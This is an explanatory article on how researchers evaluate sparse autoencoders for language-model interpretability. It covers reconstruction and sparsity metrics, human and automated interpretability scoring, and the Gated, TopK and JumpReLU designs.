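# How the standards for judging sparse autoencoders have changed

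## Sparse autoencoders and the measures used to judge them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few parts, each taken from a long learned list. Researchers apply SAEs mostly to large language models, in the hope that each part will stand for one concept a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. SAEs drew wide attention through *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

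Training an SAE to produce a list of parts is much easier than knowing whether they are the right parts, and researchers have changed how they check. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly asked people to rate the parts, or measured how closely the parts added up to the original activity. From 2025 more of them tested SAEs on practical tasks and compared the results with those of simpler tools.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

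A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The numbers computed for a particular text are the model's activations. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is how strongly it "fires" on a given token. A list of d activations is also a point in a space with d dimensions, so we can speak of directions in that space.

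Anthropic, an AI company, notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them. But they don't know what the recorded values mean. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied at Anthropic, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. In an older image classifier, Inception v1, one neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

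The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. A feature is roughly a property of the input, and a network may have a use for many more features than it has neurons. It can represent them by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space with d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Each neuron then contributes to many directions and fires for all of them.

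Superposition causes interference between features. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers on its neighbour's direction at about 0.31, the cosine of that angle. The network can remove a false reading of that size by subtracting a threshold and setting anything negative to zero. If the neighbours on both sides are active together, the false reading doubles to 0.62 and is harder to tell from an active feature. Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse,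 meaning that few are active at once.

That was a toy model, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far its results would carry over to real networks. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found some support in real language models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, they searched seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters for the neurons behind more than 100 features. In the early layers, they found combinations of polysemantic neurons that represented compound words such as "social security". In the middle layers, they found neurons seemingly dedicated to a single feature, such as whether the text is Python code, though they thought their methods could not prove that any neuron had only one meaning.

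### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, and the task is to find the directions given only the sums. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation vector from the language model. The encoder, on the first line, multiplies x by a table of learned weights W, adds a list of learned constants b, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, z, has one entry for each of the SAE's units, which are called latents. Each entry is that latent's activation, and most entries should be zero. The decoder, on the second line, uses a table D in which each column is one latent's direction. Dz multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results. Adding a second list of constants, c, gives the reconstruction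 x̂, which should be close to x.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity small over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the reconstruction at each position. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations and λ is a number the researcher picks to set how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Researchers usually hold every column of D at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and scaling up D to match.

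The latents usually outnumber the neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The training used no labels for the features to be found. One latent in a 4,096-latent run responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. On some Arabic prefixes the latent did not fire, and a different one fired instead.

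Researchers want few active latents, but the number of active latents changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore penalize total activation instead. This penalty also pushes every activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. Several later SAE variants were designed to fix this.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

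L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range as 20 to 200, so in an SAE with 65,000 latents, well under 1% are active on average.

Explained variance measures how accurate the reconstruction is:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean of all the activation vectors. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that ignored its input and returned x̄ every time would score 0.

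Accuracy and sparsity trade off against each other, so it makes sense to compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0, though this comparison can also mislead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation. Its L0 and explained variance would both be 1, but it would be a lookup table that taught people nothing.

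Explained variance also weights all errors equally, although a small error in the wrong place may make the model's predictions much worse. Loss recovered is meant to catch such errors. It is based on the language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Researchers record this loss three times: with the model unchanged, with the activations at one layer set to zero, and with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction.

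loss recovered = (loss with deletion − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with deletion − original loss)

In an invented example, the untouched model has a loss of 2.5, deletion raises it to 12.5, and the reconstruction gives 2.7. The SAE has recovered (12.5 − 2.7) / (12.5 − 2.5) = 9.8 / 10, or 98%, yet the model is visibly worse. A loss of 2.5 is about equivalent to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.7 to choosing among 15. Even a really poor reconstruction with a loss of 4.5, equivalent to 90 equally likely tokens, would score 80%. The scores are high because the loss after deletion, which sets the zero point, is so high. Guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so deletion in this example makes the model worse than uniform guessing, and almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

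Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss when they substituted its reconstructions into GPT-4. Yet the resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The 98.2% is measured against deleting the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, which destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far. Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their main SAE, but they measured it against deleting only the output of one set of neurons, which does less damage. The two percentages therefore can't be compared, and the SAE with the lower one isn't necessarily worse.

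### Probes, AUC and baselines

Unlike the measures so far, a probe tests for a particular concept. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed training a simple classifier on a network's activations without altering the network, and they compared these probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. To build a linear probe for French text, for example, a researcher collects passages labelled French or not French, runs them through the model, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for French. A good score means that the information can be recovered from the activations with a weighted sum, but it does not prove that the model uses it.

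A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used these probes to find individual neurons, and other researchers have since applied them to SAE latents. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pick the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples of a concept, then fit the probe on only those latents. If the probe works when k is 1, a single latent carries the concept, which is the goal of SAEs. But someone has to choose the concepts, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. An SAE could divide the model's activity correctly and still fail because its features don't match the concepts people chose to label.

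Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for French gives two French passages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three English ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The French passage scores higher in five of the six French–English pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing at random gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

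Whether a score of 0.83 is good depends on how well a baseline does, meaning a simpler or older method given the same task and data. If a linear probe on the raw activations scores 0.90, the SAE has made detection worse.

### What success could mean

SAEs can't be scored against known correct answers, as most machine learning models can, because no list exists of the features a language model really uses. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent "quite some time" looking for one easily measured number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. They instead combined reading through latents by eye, checking how often the latents fired, measuring the reconstruction error, and running experiments on toy models. Every measure in this section is a proxy metric, a quantity that is easy to get and stands in for one that is not. The choice of proxy matters because researchers build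 on whichever design scored best last time. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes how this produces real progress if the proxies rank SAEs correctly, but otherwise leads researchers to put effort into changes that only look like improvements.

Researchers have meant three different things by a successful SAE. The first is recovery, which means that the latents match the features the model itself uses. Recovery can be tested directly only on artificial data, where the researcher chooses the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, made some features common and most rare, and trained four SAE designs with the correct number of latents and the correct L0. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three found only 7 to 9% of the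 true features and the fourth found 43%, nearly all of them common ones. Conversely, in *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a larger artificial set of 16,384 features, some correlated and some nested inside others, and found that the design whose latents best matched the true features reconstructed poorly.

Such data assume that features are directions, which is in doubt for real models, so failing on the data is stronger evidence against an autoencoder than succeeding is evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is in any deep sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. If the second view is right, a real model has no true features for an autoencoder to recover.

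An SAE can also succeed by being understandable, so that a person can say when each latent fires and what it does. Human ratings are meant to measure this, as are automated interpretability scores, which use a language model as the judge. This goal is easily confused with recovery because the word "feature" is used for both. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. Elhage and colleagues considered that definition but preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, since a model that predicts protein structures might rely on chemistry that no human yet understands. An SAE that found such a property would have recovered a true feature but would be rated poorly. Conversely, an easily understood latent may reflect a pattern in the training text that the model never uses.

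The last meaning is usefulness. An SAE is useful if it helps someone do a job better than they could without it. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if SAEs really advance the understanding of networks, they should improve performance over strong baselines on some real task that is hard to fake. The great advantage of this standard is that it needs no list of true features. It is also demanding, and a failure can have more than one explanation. Where a researcher already has good labels, a linear probe can learn the direction it needs directly from the activations, so even a perfect list of the model's features might add nothing.

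## Human ratings and automated explanation scores in 2023

The two papers that made SAEs widely known judged them mainly by whether their latents made sense to a reader. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate the latents, then repeated the test with a language model. Huben and colleagues, who released their paper a few weeks earlier, in September 2023, used language models alone. Both teams wanted to know whether latents are easier to understand than neurons or other directions in the same activations. Researchers soon used similar scores to choose between SAEs, but the scores were much less helpful for that purpose.

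### One rater and a 14-point scale

Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer language model and did most of their analysis on the 4,096-latent SAE. They set aside 168 latents that never fired in a large sample of text and 292 that fired less than once per million tokens. They chose the latents they describe at length, such as the one for Arabic script, because they were easy to analyse. They therefore needed another test to show what a typical latent was like.

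In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), Anthropic researchers trusted human judgement more than any metric they had. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without being told which were which. Earlier work at Anthropic had looked mostly at the texts on which a neuron fired hardest, which can mislead because a neuron with several meanings may respond to only one of them at full strength. The team therefore split each unit's range of activation, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, sampled evenly from them, and had Jermyn rate each sampled interval separately.

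Jermyn first formed a hypothesis about what the unit stood for. He then used a rubric to award up to 3 points for confidence in the hypothesis, 5 for how well it fitted the tokens on which the unit fired, 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely to come next, and 3 for how specific it was. An extra point could partly make up for next-token effects that didn't fit the hypothesis, but the total could not exceed 14.

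Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it stood for. The median for latent intervals was 12. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective. Latents fitted their hypotheses better when they fired strongly than weakly, possibly because some of the learned directions were slightly off.

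A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck. But the only rater had helped write the rubric, and nobody knows how far a second rater would have agreed. The blinding may also have been weak, since latents fire on far fewer tokens than neurons do and an experienced rater might recognise them by their sparsity. And neurons were an easy baseline to beat, because the superposition hypothesis predicts that they will be hard to interpret.

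### Automated scoring, step by step

Rating by hand is too slow for an SAE with thousands of latents. At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already handed this work to GPT-4 for individual neurons. Huben and colleagues applied the procedure to latents as follows:

1. They ran the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how strongly the latent fired on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
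2. From the 20 fragments with the strongest firing, they showed five to GPT-4, with the activations marked, and asked it to describe when the latent fires.
3. They gave this description to GPT-3.5 together with ten new fragments, and asked it to predict the latent's activation on each token. Five of the fragments contained strong firing, and the other five came at random from those where the latent fired at all.
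4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. That correlation is the latent's score. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that the description was no help.

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons reached a score of 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. A neuron may score low because it has many meanings, because it has one meaning that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 missed the pattern. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those that people wrote.

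Bricken and colleagues built a stricter version with Anthropic's model Claude 2. They gave the model 49 examples for each latent, drawn from the whole range of activation, and had it make predictions for 60 new ones. Twenty of the 60 contained the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, but in other contexts, so the description "the word 'the'" will score badly if the latent fires on "the" only in texts about machine learning. Latents again scored clearly higher than neurons.

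The team also asked Claude to judge, from the description alone, which tokens the latent would make more likely to come next. Claude averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than the scores for predicting where a latent fires, because SAE training makes no use of a latent's effect on the model's output. If a description based largely on where a latent fires also predicts that effect, the latent is probably more than a pattern in the training text. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the typical latent is interpretable, and much more so than the typical neuron.

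### Latents against other directions

Huben and colleagues chose harder baselines than neurons. They trained SAEs mainly on the residual stream of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. In their main comparison, the SAEs had twice as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or 1,024 for the smaller model. They compared the scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of four other methods. One baseline used the individual positions in the activation vector, and another used random directions. The other two were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary as independently of one another as possible.

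In the early layers, the latents scored far higher than everything else, but the advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in the second-to-last layer, and the SAE brought hardly any improvement in the last layer. Huben and colleagues suggested that SAEs may work less well in late layers. They also suggested that the scoring may fail there, because late latents are often easiest to describe by what they make the model write, and GPT-4 was shown only where they fire.

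The paper claimed that SAE latents are more interpretable than directions found by the alternatives, but their absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in one layer, which the team listed without selection, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'". The one with the negative score was described as "actions performed by a subject or object", which is so broad that it would fit a great deal of text.

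The scores also don't measure how much of the model's activity the latents cover, so an SAE can score well while leaving out whatever is hard to describe. Average scores barely changed with the size of the SAE, even when it had fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions, though small SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. When Huben and colleagues replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions worsened from the equivalent of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens to choosing among 40.

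### Cheaper tests and their agreement with people

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, and most of the answers are zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced this task with yes-or-no questions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, writes each latent's description from 40 short examples. In a test called detection, a language model is given the description and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a new passage. For a latent described as firing on movement or change, often a return or reversal, the model should accept a passage about being "forced to retreat" and reject one about frozen pizzas. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones on which the latent fires.

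Paulo and colleagues estimated that, with Llama as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents would cost about $18,700 by token-by-token prediction, $676 by fuzzing and $588 by detection. They also had people rate 81 descriptions against passages of text, on a scale from "not related" to a full account of where the latent fires. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for token-by-token prediction and 0.59 for detection. Automated scores therefore agree with human ratings only loosely, and people may see no difference between two SAEs whose scores differ slightly.

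### What moves a score besides the latent

Scores depend heavily on which passages are used for testing. Huben and colleagues got much lower scores when they tested descriptions only on random fragments, though SAE latents still beat the baselines. With so few tokens, random fragments contain hardly any strong firing, so these scores are probably too low, just as scores from a sample rich in strong firing are too high. Paulo and colleagues found that when the language model was given only the strongest examples to describe, it wrote specific descriptions that missed much of the weaker firing. A test that also uses only the strongest examples can't detect this.

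Bricken and colleagues weighted the test passages to match ordinary text, but this did not solve the problem, because nearly all the weight went to passages where the latent was inactive. A judge could then do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, while even a few false positives sharply lowered a description's score. Scores for many latents fell to near zero. Scores for neurons, which fire more often, fell less.

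The score also depends on the language models used. When Paulo and colleagues had Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet predict activations from the same descriptions, Claude's predictions scored higher on average. The wording of the descriptions matters too. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantic Regexes* that descriptions in ordinary English can be vague and inconsistent. Their structured notation was just as accurate, but shorter and more consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing descriptions and test them on purpose-built prompts, which produced better descriptions than a single attempt. Some of the low scores of 2023 may therefore reflect poor descriptions of clear latents.

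High scores show only a correlation between a description and firing. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2's neurons, including by intervening on the neurons. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts GPT-4 had assigned to them. A latent's effect can also be easy to describe when the texts that trigger it are not. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6, where guessing gives about 0.5. Latents in untrained models can score well too, as Bricken and colleagues had already noticed in a model with shuffled weights.

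These weaknesses mattered less while researchers were comparing latents with neurons, because the difference was so large. Different SAEs are much more alike. Karvonen and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), write that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart by their automated scores. They add that papers proposing new designs have usually focused mainly on reconstruction at a given sparsity, with secondary or inconclusive interpretability results.

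### Latents that fire all the time

Averaging may be part of the problem. Researchers usually score a sample of latents and take the plain mean, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens counts as much as one that fires on every other token. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrated the problem with an invented SAE in which most latents each respond to one particular pair of words and a small group does all the reconstruction, so the mean would mostly reflect the word-pair latents.

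Suppose the layer has 1,000 dimensions and the SAE has 100,000 latents. A thousand of the latents each copy one of the layer's activations. (The encoder can add a constant large enough to keep every number positive, and the decoder can subtract it again.) These latents fire on every token and are no easier to interpret than the raw activations. The other 99,000 each fire on a single word pair, such as "of the", and contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. If the word-pair latents score 1 and the copying latents score 0, the unweighted average is 0.99. The SAE also reconstructs the activations perfectly, even though it explains nothing about them.

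Smith and colleagues recommend also calculating an average in which each latent counts in proportion to how often it fires:

weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here s is a latent's score and f is the share of tokens on which it fires. In the example, the copying latents' frequencies add up to 1,000. Each token completes only one word pair, so the word-pair latents' frequencies add up to at most 1, and the weighted score is at most about 1/1,001, or 0.001. The plain average describes a latent picked at random from the SAE's list, while the weighted average describes one picked from the latents active on a typical piece of text, which are the ones a person inspecting the model would see.

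The frequencies in the denominator add up to L0, so this SAE has an L0 of about 1,001, which would look suspicious to anyone who checked. An SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 60, well within the usual range, could have a milder form of the same problem without raising suspicion. If 30 of its latents fire on every token and score 0, and the rest score 0.8, the plain average is still 0.80. But on average half of the latents active on a token are unreadable, so the weighted score is 0.40.

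Smith and colleagues found such latents in real SAEs. They trained several designs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and latents firing on more than about 10% of tokens often seemed impossible to interpret. The usual sparsity penalties allow this because they control only the average firing frequency, so a few latents can fire very often if many others rarely fire. Unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern across the designs, but weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all of them. One exception was a design with an extra penalty on frequent firing. Its weighted scores began to rise again at high L0, and the team had no good explanation for that. Weighting also makes the result depend on the text used, since a latent that is rare in web pages may be common in chat.

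A low weighted score does not prove that an SAE is bad. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that frequent latents might be meaningful directions that nobody could yet interpret. They also warned that their penalty might only split each frequent latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. A reader of their post argued that frequent latents could together span a multidimensional feature that the model uses constantly, and each would then look meaningless by itself. Splitting them up might raise the interpretability score while taking the SAE further from the features the model uses. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible, but saw no harm in an ad hoc training method as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader replied that automated interpretability scores do not reliably do that.

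## The 2024 contest over reconstruction at a given sparsity

Researchers could rarely distinguish SAE designs by their interpretability scores, but they could by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They train several SAEs of one design at different sparsity settings and plot each one's reconstruction accuracy against its L0. They call a design a Pareto improvement over another if its curve is better at every L0. Between April and July 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three new designs, and each team presented a better curve as a main result.

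### Gated SAEs

The standard sparsity penalty makes activations too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. Suppose a single latent has to represent a feature of strength a. Training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's activation. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so the activation is too low by λ/2 however long training lasts.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that the encoder does two jobs. It decides which latents are active and how strongly each one fires, and only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE separates the two:

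gate = 1 if Wx + b > 0, otherwise 0

size = ReLU(rWx + b′)

z = gate × size

Both lines use the same directions W, with a separate scale r and constant b′ for the size, so the design adds few parameters. The penalty applies only to the positive part of Wx + b. To stop the penalty from closing every gate, the team also required the same values to give a good reconstruction when passed through a frozen copy of the decoder.

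The team tested the design on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A training step for a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered almost everywhere, and in many places they needed only half the L0 for the same loss recovered. Correcting shrinkage explained little of this advantage. When the team froze a trained standard SAE's directions and corrected only the sizes of its activations, most of the gap remained, so the Gated SAEs had apparently learned better directions.

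The two designs differed much less in human ratings. Twelve raters, all authors or colleagues, judged whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2). They did not know which design each latent came from, though a technical problem weakened the blinding for some Gemma latents. Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the team concluded that the two designs were similarly interpretable. This is some evidence that the better curve did not make latents less interpretable, but only weak evidence that halving the number of active latents made them easier to understand.

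### TopK SAEs and OpenAI's other measures

With a penalty on total activation, researchers also have to guess which λ will produce the L0 they want. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty. Their TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so k fixes L0 in advance. The training loss is just the squared error, with no term that shrinks the activations.

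The team also reduced the number of dead latents, which stop firing during training and waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. The team initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With these changes, the SAE with 16 million latents had only 7% dead.

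At 32,768 latents, TopK had a clearly better curve than the standard ReLU design and about the same curve as Gated SAEs. Its lead over the standard design grew with the number of latents. When the researchers substituted the reconstructions into the language model, TopK's reconstructions also damaged the model's predictions less than those from other designs with the same squared error.

Gao and colleagues' goal was latents that would be useful in applications, rather than better reconstruction at a given sparsity. They therefore added three other kinds of test to the usual check on the language model's predictions.

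The first measure used 61 labelled datasets on properties such as sentiment and language. For each dataset, the team fitted a probe to one latent at a time and kept the lowest loss. Single channels of the residual stream, probed the same way, scored 0.600, and a probe that always answered "50%" would score 0.693. The GPT-4 SAEs did better than the raw channels and improved as training went on, though their training did not use the labels. TopK also did better than the standard design. But the team called the measure "quite noisy" and wanted more and better datasets. Single channels were also an easy baseline to beat, as neurons had been in the 2023 ratings, and a linear probe that can use every channel is much harder to beat.

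The second test checked whether latents had simple explanations. The team had found that automated scores were too high for broad descriptions. One latent fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description covering every "stop" still scored well. They therefore used a program that takes texts on which a latent fires, cuts each to the shortest ending that still triggers it, and replaces any words that don't matter with wildcards. These patterns caught more than 1.5 times as much of the firing in TopK SAEs as in standard ones, with only slightly more false alarms. However, much of the weaker firing had no clear single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

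For the third test, the team deleted one latent at a time and counted how many of the model's outputs changed, using

effective number of outputs changed = (sum of the sizes of the changes)² / (sum of the squared changes)

The measure of how many outputs a deletion affects equals m if m outputs change equally and the rest stay the same. In GPT-2 small, deleting a latent affected the equivalent of 10 to 14% of the outputs, compared with 60% for deleting a channel of the residual stream.

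All of these measures generally improved with more latents. Raising L0 improved the probe results and narrowed the effects of deletion, but it made latents harder to explain with word patterns. The curve compares designs at a given L0, so it doesn't show which L0 to choose. The pattern test could also give misleadingly good results at extreme settings. An SAE with 2,048 latents and an L0 of 512 was easy to explain because its latents fired on a quarter of all tokens on average, and a pattern that matches nearly everything will often be right about such latents.

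### JumpReLU SAEs

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, though some tokens probably need more than others. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) instead gave each latent its own threshold. Activations below the threshold are set to zero, and the rest pass through unchanged.

Suppose a latent's input is 5 when its feature is present and, because of interference from other features, 1 when it is absent. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, so the latent fires when it shouldn't. Subtracting 1 before the ReLU fixes this but shrinks the true activation to 4. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 outputs 5 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Gated SAEs are mathematically equivalent to this design but use a different training loss.

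The new loss is the squared error plus λ times the actual number of active latents. This had seemed impossible to train because, for a given token, a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a latent on or off all at once, which leaves no slope to follow. But the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly. Raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off for the few tokens that were just above it. For each of those tokens, this lowers the loss by λ but typically adds some reconstruction error. The team estimated the net effect from tokens close to the threshold, and training moves the threshold until the two effects are equal.

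In tests on Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents per SAE, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had better reconstruction at a given sparsity than Gated SAEs, and matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs. They were also more efficient to train than either. The researchers called them a "mild improvement" on existing methods.

Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 SAEs and rated the three designs about the same. In an automated study of 154 SAEs, Google's Gemini Flash wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict the latents' activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher than Gated ones on average, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. An SAE with random weights scored much lower, though its average was still clearly above zero. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so the test could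 not detect descriptions that fail on new text.

Latents that fire on over 10% of tokens are hard to interpret, and JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more of them than Gated SAEs did. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80. But 80 of them would account for at least eight of the latents active on an average token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a change to the loss could remove them, but thought this might lower JumpReLU's reconstruction quality at a given sparsity towards that of Gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead came from latents that people found hard to interpret.

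### Why researchers relied on the curve

The curve is easy to produce. The JumpReLU team needed only about two million tokens of ordinary text to evaluate an SAE, with no labels, raters or second language model. The curve also makes differences between SAEs easy to see. Gated and standard SAEs had visibly separate curves, although hundreds of human ratings had failed to establish a difference between them.

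Researchers had few alternatives to judging SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team complained that experiments on language models are slow and have no known right answers. They tried SAEs on toy models, but found one too simple to be informative and ran into difficulties with others. They thought automated interpretability scores added something to "cheap metrics like L0 and loss recovered", but warned of systematic biases. They also announced their next design, which they called "a moderate Pareto-improvement".

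The known faults of loss recovered did not affect the contest much either. Scores from different parts of a model can't be compared, because deletion does more damage in some parts than in others. But as Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted in the Gated SAE paper, changing the zero point only relabels the vertical axis, so designs tested on the same part keep their order. For JumpReLU, the Google DeepMind researchers reported the raw increase in loss, which also allows comparisons between parts.

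A correct ranking by reconstruction is useful only if better reconstruction makes the latents better. Gao and colleagues showed that it need not, with their example of an SAE that has unlimited latents and uses one at a time. In two dimensions, 360 latents with directions one degree apart could reproduce any activation to within 0.9% of its length at an L0 of 1, because the closest direction is never more than half a degree off. But if the activations were sums of two or three meaningful features, each latent would stand for a narrow range of mixtures, and none would need to match any of the features.

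Nobody could build such an SAE for a real language model, because the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But ordinary training rewards milder versions of the same trick. An SAE can use one fewer active latent by merging two features that often occur together. It can also activate only a specific latent, such as one for the word "short", when a general latent for words beginning with "s" should be active too. The second case is called feature absorption, and Matryoshka SAEs were a later attempt to reduce it. Gao and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare the squared error of SAEs of different sizes, because a larger SAE can reconstruct more accurately whether or not its latents are any good.

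### Tests where the answers were known

Three teams in 2024 looked for tasks inside language models where they could say in advance which features mattered.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The task depends on three facts about the sentence, which are the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and the order in which the two first appear. The team made a feature for each possible value of each fact by averaging the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracting the overall average. To replace Mary with Anna, they subtracted Mary's feature and added Anna's. In at least 80% of cases, the model then gave the same answer as when they inserted activations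 from a real sentence about Anna. This was a weak test for the repeated name, because the model often gave that same answer without any edit.

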